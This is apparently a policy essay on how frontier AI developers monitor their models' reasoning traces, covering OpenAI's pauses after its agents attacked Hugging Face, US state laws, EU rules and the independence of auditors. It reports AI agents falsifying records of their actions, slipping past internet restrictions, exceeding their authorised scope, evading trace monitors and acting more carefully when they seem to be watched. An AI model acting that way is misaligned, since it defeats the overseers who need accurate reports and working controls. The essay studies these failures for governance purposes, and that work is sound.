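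The new rule on pausing activity may matter more than the wider coverage. In June, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Now staff are paged at any hour for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who isn't sure no longer has to justify the interruption to colleagues who want their results.

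However, this gives OpenAI a new reason to keep serious alerts rare, since any that staff can't clear within half an hour now stops work. The company could reduce these alerts by improving its models or by raising the threshold, and the published plan gives outsiders no way to tell which it has done. The monitors also depend on what the models write, and Astra's traces are less informative than Sol's.

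OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California to amend SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to require monitoring during training and evaluation. This would be good for safety, and it would also impose on OpenAI's rivals a burden that OpenAI already bears.

### The pauses and the shelved release

After the incident, OpenAI took steps that delayed its work and cost it money. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

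OpenAI has been inconsistent about why it did this. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," but its own posts name the incident as one of two developments behind them. The other was evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pause. The pause is good evidence that a written commitment can hold under commercial pressure if the framework alone caused it, but much weaker evidence if the public failure in the Hugging Face incident was also necessary. The incident and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework alone would have been enough.

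The pause was also limited. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it announced that the model might be Critical. The company says the work came at "great cost" but gives no figure.

OpenAI paused briefly, but Anthropic, its closest rival, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, the kind of document that had replaced the old pledge under its new policy. Anthropic's confidence was awkwardly timed, because it had recently disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Meta had made a similar disclosure, according to Axios'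 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic had changed course by August 31, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers. These were real sacrifices, and the company was evidently still able to stop work after dropping its pledge. But halting an evaluation is an ambiguous sign of scrutiny, because it prevents another accident but also keeps the company from learning what the test would have found while the halt lasts.

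OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the first account is right, OpenAI announced a general pause within five days of the event. It had taken about eight weeks after the sighting in late May to understand what its agents were doing.

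The strongest evidence that scrutiny can override commercial pressure is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of September 28, wrote that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The financial loss was probably moderate, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

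Employees of the frontier companies also signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Axios describes it as an effort that the companies had joined, notes that they prefer the mild word "pacing," and says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping." The letter is some evidence that people with inside knowledge think competition is pushing development too fast. Signing it was a risk for them because their pay and prospects depend on the companies' success. But their signatures don't oblige the companies to delay anything, and a general call for slower development doesn't identify any test that a company skipped.

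### Does scrutiny hold before a public failure?

Nearly all of these decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Promises to admit embedded evaluators followed in September. In terms of the earlier game, the penalty for cutting scrutiny had become much larger, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused.

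One case does not fit this pattern. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it learned to build new evaluations, before the public had blamed it for anything. But the model was only being used internally, so the pause probably cost very little revenue.

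The GPT-6.1 decision has the opposite weakness, because it involved a planned product but came ten weeks after a public disaster. It would be much more convincing if a company delayed a valuable release because of something its staff read in a trace, at a time when no regulator or journalist was asking questions. Such a decision could easily stay secret, as could a decision to release the model despite the trace, because companies have little reason to announce either.

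## Which governance regimes depend on this scrutiny, and how does pressure weaken them?

Companies have little reason to announce what they find in a model's reasoning, so governments have begun to require some disclosure by law. Under most of the resulting regimes, the developer writes its own safety framework, tests its own models and reports the results, and a public body checks part of the report.

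California set the pattern in the United States. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts he convened after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that does not require audits.

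*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators who act early may entrench the wrong rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Better evidence should then help legislators write better laws.

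The approach therefore depends on companies collecting evidence. If a developer doesn't read its models' reasoning traces, it has less to disclose, the state has less to check, and the next legislature learns less.

Verification is also the weaker part of SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is fair, because although the state receives summaries and incident reports and the attorney general can sue, SB 53 itself gives nobody the power to inspect a developer's records.

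The Carnegie report is more favourable to the law but says California needs to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives the companies' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit it, but they suggest that few people have the expertise to do this checking.

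### The regimes compared

The state entries in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025, a copy of the enacted law), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (as amended in March 2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

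California's start date comes from a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The entry on the White House Accord is based on September 2026 reports by the Associated Press and NDTV Profit.

| Regime | Who is covered | What the developer must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Does it mention reasoning traces? |
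|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow its own framework; summarise risk assessments at release; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 | No |
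| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much the same as New York, plus an independent audit every year | An auditor the developer hires, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models above about 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the code, also send a framework and model report to the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Yes, in the code |
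| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls and a board committee; hire an outside auditor | The outside auditor and a presidential appointee | None | Signed September 29, 2026 | Not in the reported terms |

The state laws come closest to addressing reasoning traces where they require a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer could describe a plan to read traces, but it could instead describe only network alarms.

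No state law requires a developer to measure monitorability either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers run standard tests of it and report the results in model cards, but this is voluntary. OpenAI published the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, but a more secretive competitor could probably have withheld such a result.

### What the European rules say about reasoning

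Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Their statement (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements but can do so another way. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists four risks that every signatory must manage: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

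According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's appendices require signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and to give those evaluators adequate access. Examples include access to chains of thought, the model's internal activity, and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

An evaluator who wants to read traces can therefore cite a text that supports the request, which an evaluator in California cannot do. But if traces are only an example of what adequate access might include, a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need them.

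Signatories can also avoid outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when they have already shown that the model is about as safe as another that has passed assessment. This is sensible for a minor update, but a model's reasoning can become less informative from one update to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading trace monitoring. A developer that looked only at capability scores might well call two such models equally safe. The second is when they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, a condition that a company in a hurry to launch may find easy to meet.

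According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safeguards a signatory may choose if it judges a risk unacceptable. So the code recognises traces as useful but leaves developers a lot of discretion over when to rely on them, because they judge the risk themselves.

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act does not mention reasoning traces.

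Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan because it has misread the applicant's income. A log might record the time, the recommendation and the name of the clerk who confirmed it. That log could satisfy the law without showing the mistake, which might be obvious in the system's reasoning trace. A bank that uses a closed model couldn't log the raw trace. A clerk with 30 seconds per application also can't provide much oversight.

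The EU has also delayed these duties. Those for uses such as hiring and lending were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was a practical reason for a delay. But a bank that had already paid for logging must now compete for 16 months with banks that put off that expense.

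### Promises that companies write for themselves

Commercial pressure can weaken these regimes before anyone tests a model, because developers choose what to promise. Under all three state laws, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty. This makes voluntary promises binding, which is probably the most valuable thing these laws do, but it also makes precise promises riskier for the developer than vague ones.

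Suppose one developer promises to monitor the raw traces of every internal agent and to review serious alerts within a day, while its rival promises "appropriate oversight of internal use." If both review only 70% of serious alerts within a day, the first has broken the law but the second probably hasn't, so a sensible lawyer would advise the first to make its promise vaguer.

New York's wording gives companies slightly less discretion. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York office can also make rules to implement the law, and might use that power to reject a framework that is mostly generalities.

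OpenAI pledged not to accept further declines in monitoring beyond a limit it did not specify. If it had put the same words in a framework covered by SB 53, the attorney general would have had nothing definite to enforce.

A developer can also weaken a precise promise later. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Even if that pledge had been part of a framework under the law, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. OpenAI had gone further in 2025 with a clause that lets it adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. A company with such a clause can comply fully with its framework while responding to the competitive pressure that the framework is supposed to resist.

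The penalties are small compared with what a company can save. In the earlier invented example, reading traces and reviewing alerts cost about $11 million a year. If the company did neither, California's attorney general would have to prove 11 violations in a year, and win the maximum penalty for each, to cancel out the savings. In New York and Illinois, five violations would be enough. The laws don't specify how to count violations, so a court that treated every neglected alert as a separate violation could impose far larger penalties.

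The EU's maximum fine is more of a threat. The example company expected $10 million a day from its new model. If that were its entire revenue, it would earn $3.65 billion a year and face a fine of up to about $110 million, ten times the cost of monitoring. That is still well below the $300 million in revenue that a 30-day delay would postpone, although the company would earn some of that revenue later.

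### What companies may black out

All three state laws let developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers can easily justify redacting reasoning traces. Rivals would want a frontier model's long traces for distillation, and a trace from a hacking test may contain instructions for an attack. A developer could remove every excerpt in good faith, but it could also remove one because the model had written something embarrassing, and the redaction and its explanation would look much the same to a reader. The developer makes the initial decision, which stands unless someone in government becomes suspicious enough to challenge it.

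New York's law shows how a state's access to developers' safety documents can shrink during negotiations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety protocols. The final text lets developers redact the frameworks they publish and gives the state no automatic right to the full version. The new office may restore some of this access, since it can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and additional information after an incident.

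Illinois law gives auditors more access than it gives state officials. A developer must give its auditor unredacted copies of everything it publishes under the law, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. However, the developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can restrict notes and copies. The state receives a redacted audit report, even when it asks for access. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, although it creates no clear way for the state to obtain them.

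The restrictions on notes could matter a lot for examining traces. METR's investigators found patterns in the Hugging Face case by comparing more than a thousand transcripts, and AI did much of the analysis. An auditor who can't take notes or copy text would find it very hard to work that way, unless the developer provided the tools on its own computers.

Secrecy also weakens the pressure of bad publicity. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Customers won't be able to tell from these reports which developers keep having incidents, though there are good reasons to keep an unrepaired security flaw confidential.

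### The dispute over audits

Audits are the clearest example of a public fight between companies and legislators over scrutiny. California's vetoed bill would have required audits, but its successor does not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to require independent annual audits of frontier developers.

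Shaw Local, an Illinois news outlet, reported on the debate over the bill that May. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called its requirements modest for a technology whose developers seem unable to reliably predict or control it. The American Innovators Network, Jeremy Kudon's coalition of startups, opposed the audits as an "expensive requirement" for young companies with few or no lawyers. TechNet, an industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, said nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor.

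OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models appear most often in this debate, instead testified in favour of the bill, and the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. Their support may have been self-interested, since they can afford an audit, the law imposes the same cost on their large rivals, and OpenAI said that it wanted a national standard. Still, it shows that not all AI companies oppose every audit requirement.

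Amendments to the audit provisions specify who may conduct an audit and what it must cover, protect proprietary information, and postpone the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and a safety group called Secure AI had all contributed requests or recommendations, and Shaw Local doesn't identify who asked for the delay. Auditors and developers probably needed time to prepare, but AI companies may release several generations of models before the first audit, and reasoning traces could be much less informative by then.

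The audit's scope is a bigger limitation than its start date. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. If the developer has committed in that framework to monitoring raw traces, the auditor can reasonably ask for a sample of traces, the alerts and records of how staff responded. But if the developer has committed only to "appropriate oversight," it can argue that the auditor doesn't need them. A vague framework therefore weakens the audit too, even if the auditor is capable. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which is a separate weakness.

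New York's bill lost more during negotiations. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original version required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Under that version, two proven violations could have cost a developer $40 million, nearly four times the example company's yearly monitoring cost. The final version caps the penalty for two violations at $4 million.

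Governor Kathy Hochul explained the changes by saying that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill into line with California's law, as industry lobbyists wanted. That doesn't prove lobbying caused the changes, because a governor could also prefer matching laws for practical reasons.

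Thresholds matter as much as duties because they determine which developers the duties apply to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the law's main definitions by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, California will have to pass another law to cover them, and companies will have another chance to lobby against it.

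### The industry's case

The Illinois audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the objection about startups is weaker than it sounds. If an audit cost $2 million, a company just above that line would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it. Kudon replied that $500 million will not be very much money as the industry grows, and that small companies adapting a large model might count as frontier developers. He may be right about the second point, because the definition counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later modifications. But a small company covered this way would have to publish basic information about its model and report critical incidents, and would need an audit only if its revenue also passed the threshold.

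TechNet's point about standards is harder to answer, at least for reasoning traces. Researchers still disagree about how to measure monitorability, so two competent auditors could read the same traces and reach different conclusions about whether a company's monitoring was adequate. A developer could then suffer for a judgment that the next auditor would reverse, or could choose the more lenient auditor. On the other hand, auditing standards usually develop because somebody has to carry out audits, and waiting for agreement could take a long time.

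Lawyers disagree about how much the states' rules conflict. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and says they amount to a national standard in practice. The texts mostly support the second view, since the main definitions are nearly identical and a developer can meet all the reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. Extra filings and fees are a burden, but they don't force a company to break one state's law to obey another's. Conflicts could arise if New York writes detailed rules and other states write different ones.

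Delay is potentially the largest cost to companies, and a badly designed regime can cause long delays. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. It describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a supposedly voluntary testing programme. According to the essay, the programme became a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, and the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears.

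The complaint is reasonable, even though the author has an interest in faster releases. A company can plan for a two-week review with published criteria. Without criteria or a deadline, it can't plan, and it may conclude that a clean-looking trace is its best chance of getting through. Clear rules would therefore help honest developers, and may be part of why large companies have supported the state laws.

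### When nobody looks

The hardest problem for "trust but verify" is that a developer can comply while knowing little about its own risks. Each state law requires a large developer to send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a developer that has assessed very little can send very little. The developer's framework must describe an approach to internal risks, but the developer decides how thorough that approach is.

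Incident reporting has the same weakness, because its deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting at the latest when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that finds an incident in its traces on Monday may therefore have to report it by Thursday, but the deadline never starts for a rival that has the same incident in its records and never reads them.

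OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while nobody at OpenAI was monitoring their reasoning, so the case is a useful test of these rules. Under the state laws, most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. No public account of the break-in describes such harm.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way showing a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. Some of the agents had falsified records of their actions, and they were taking a test of hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could argue either way whether the incident qualified. The best evidence would be what the agents wrote about their intentions, but OpenAI did not understand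 what had happened until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

The rules on transparency reports would have caught even less. A developer has to publish a report when it makes a model available to outsiders. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for it. The laws do cover internal use through the frameworks and quarterly summaries, but those depend on what the company chooses to assess.

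None of the three laws requires a developer to keep its reasoning traces. The five-year rule applies to the unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. OpenAI kept enough traces to reconstruct the attack, but a company that deleted its traces every week would not break any of these laws unless it had promised in its framework to keep them longer.

The ban on misleading statements might discourage deliberate ignorance. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk, but is protected if it spoke in good faith and its claim was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that hasn't read its model's traces may sincerely believe the model is safe, but it couldn't honestly say so after reading an alarming one. Ignorance would be much less attractive if a court considered it unreasonable to make that claim without checking.

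Whistleblowers fill some of the remaining gap. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. New York's act has no comparable protection. Employees in these roles are the most likely to know that a manager ignored an alarming trace, but they can report a problem only if somebody has seen it.

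### Washington's part

Federal rules could strengthen the state laws or replace them. Benedetto and Lewis (2026) report that members of Congress introduced two relevant bills in July. The bipartisan Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports from advanced AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems. In November, the Carnegie report described the federal government as still grappling with these questions, which suggests neither bill had become law.

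Independent evaluation would add to the rules in California and New York, as long as the evaluators could read raw traces. But California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A weaker federal law could therefore leave Californians with weaker rules than they have now. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as admitting that SB 53 "does a little, not enough," which makes it an unpromising upper limit for rules nationwide.

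The White House Accord provides for an outside auditor, which California currently does not require, but it gives nobody a way to enforce that promise. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The displeasure might worry the company more, since the government can hold up releases and is also a customer. That gives companies a reason to please the administration, but not necessarily to read their models' reasoning.

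The details may depend on a task force under Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose in October to lead the government's work on advanced AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed giving the federal government more information about how developers use AI to build new models. The proposal would cover some of the internal work that the state transparency reports miss. But it would still be a disclosure rule, so a developer could report that it uses thousands of agents without having read what any of them wrote.

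## Can auditors chosen and paid by developers be independent?

An outside auditor could ask to see what those thousands of agents wrote, even if nobody at the company had read it. How hard the auditor presses may depend on its relationship with the company. The developer usually selects the auditor, pays it and controls much of what it sees. A developer that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois requires audits but still has the developer choose and pay the auditor.

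Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. The future contract is worth V = $10 million. If an unfavourable report would lose the firm that contract with probability q, honesty costs it qV on average. A falsely favourable report costs rL, where r is the chance that somebody exposes it and L is the business the firm would then lose. Honesty pays only if

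rL > qV.

If q is one half, an honest report costs the auditor $5 million. If exposure would cost $20 million but has only a 10% chance of happening, a false report has an expected cost of $2 million. An auditor in this position can favor the developer without lying, by reading fewer traces, accepting the developer's explanation of an odd one, or calling a serious weakness a minor one.

Exposure seems especially unlikely with reasoning traces, because the developer may hold the only readable copy and competent auditors can disagree about what the text shows. An auditor that refuses payment still depends on the developer, though less, because the developer can end its work by withdrawing access.

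### What an auditor of reasoning traces needs

The auditor needs the raw text, because a summary may leave out the one sentence that matters. It also needs to choose its own sample. In the earlier invented case, 100 of a day's million transcripts contained real misconduct. A random sample of n transcripts includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 1,000 transcripts and 95% for 30,000. At the earlier price, an AI monitor could read all 30,000 for $150. If the developer picks the transcripts, the calculation no longer applies, however many it hands over.

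The sample should include transcripts from training and ordinary internal use, because models may behave differently when an auditor tests them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers were more cautious and the reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their traces that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor that reads only traces from its own tests may therefore see unusually careful reasoning without being able to tell that it is unusual.

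Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. The claim about documents is too strong for reasoning traces, which software can search. But no transcript from the Hugging Face case could explain why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on June 27, so an auditor would have to ask the staff.

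All this takes time, probably much more than the six days METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI. The auditor also has to be free to publish its conclusions and explain what it couldn't check. A confidential report might persuade a conscientious executive, but customers and legislators would learn nothing from it, and nobody outside the company could challenge a bad one.

### The experiment in Gujarat

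The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested an alternative with 473 plants.

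The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups, one of which carried on as before. In the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so that no plant could reward or punish its auditor. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

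Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For particulates, which include soot and dust, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the other group. The average reduction was modest, but it shows that more honest auditing can lead companies to pollute less.

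The results fit the inequality above. Random assignment and central payment reduce q, re-inspection raises r, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly. But Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, and a government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't count on the same result.

### How much would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the auditors, and this would work as well for six companies as for 473 plants. Random assignment would be harder. If only four organisations are qualified and two of them have other business with the developer, the draw would be between the other two. Rotation would also replace auditors who had spent months learning a company's systems. But even a draw between two candidates would stop a developer from promising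 next year's work to the friendlier one.

Re-inspecting reasoning traces might be easier than re-inspecting plants was in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so a technician who returns later is not measuring the same emissions, but a second auditor can read the same stored trace as the first. The developer would have to keep its traces and trust another outsider with secret material.

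Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part, because Gujarat's auditors measured a quantity against a legal limit, whereas nobody knows the true amount of misconduct in a million transcripts. An overseer could insert transcripts containing known misconduct and count how many the auditor finds. This would catch a lazy auditor but would only test for problems that somebody had already thought of.

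Credit-rating agencies are a closer match in one respect, because a few firms dominate their market. Bond issuers pay for the ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis they could approach several agencies and use the most favourable result. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasting of house prices was also to blame, so the payment arrangement doesn't explain all of the downgrades. But the agencies had valuable reputations to lose, and that evidently wasn't enough to make their ratings reliable.

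### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In his September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask that evaluators see what senior staff doing comparable work can see, and speak to relevant employees one to one. Finally, they call for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which addresses the threat of losing the next contract.

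The table compares what the companies have set up since then with testing by a government institute. The entries on Anthropic draw mainly on *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The entries on OpenAI draw mainly on Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the agreements at length.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What it may publish |
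|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | OpenAI | Agreed models and records, with limits on which staff they can consult | Conclusions subject to redaction; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
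| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government, if the developer agrees to testing | What the developer agrees to provide | Depends on the agreement |

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. This appears to conflict with the Forum's condition about other business, and it means Accenture could lose much more than the audit fee if it upsets Anthropic.

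METR takes no payment from developers, so it has no paid contract to protect, though it does accept free access and computing from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question its redactions without revealing the redacted material.

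The ban on seeing model architecture matters for anyone auditing traces, because architecture affects how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. METR could partly make up for the ban by testing how well the model solves problems without written steps.

In an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

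METR published these findings on November 5. NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was then planning to sell shares to the public later that month. The finding of faster progress was also awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had recently called for slower progress across the industry. This is good evidence that an evaluator chosen by a developer can publish an unwelcome conclusion at a bad time for the company.

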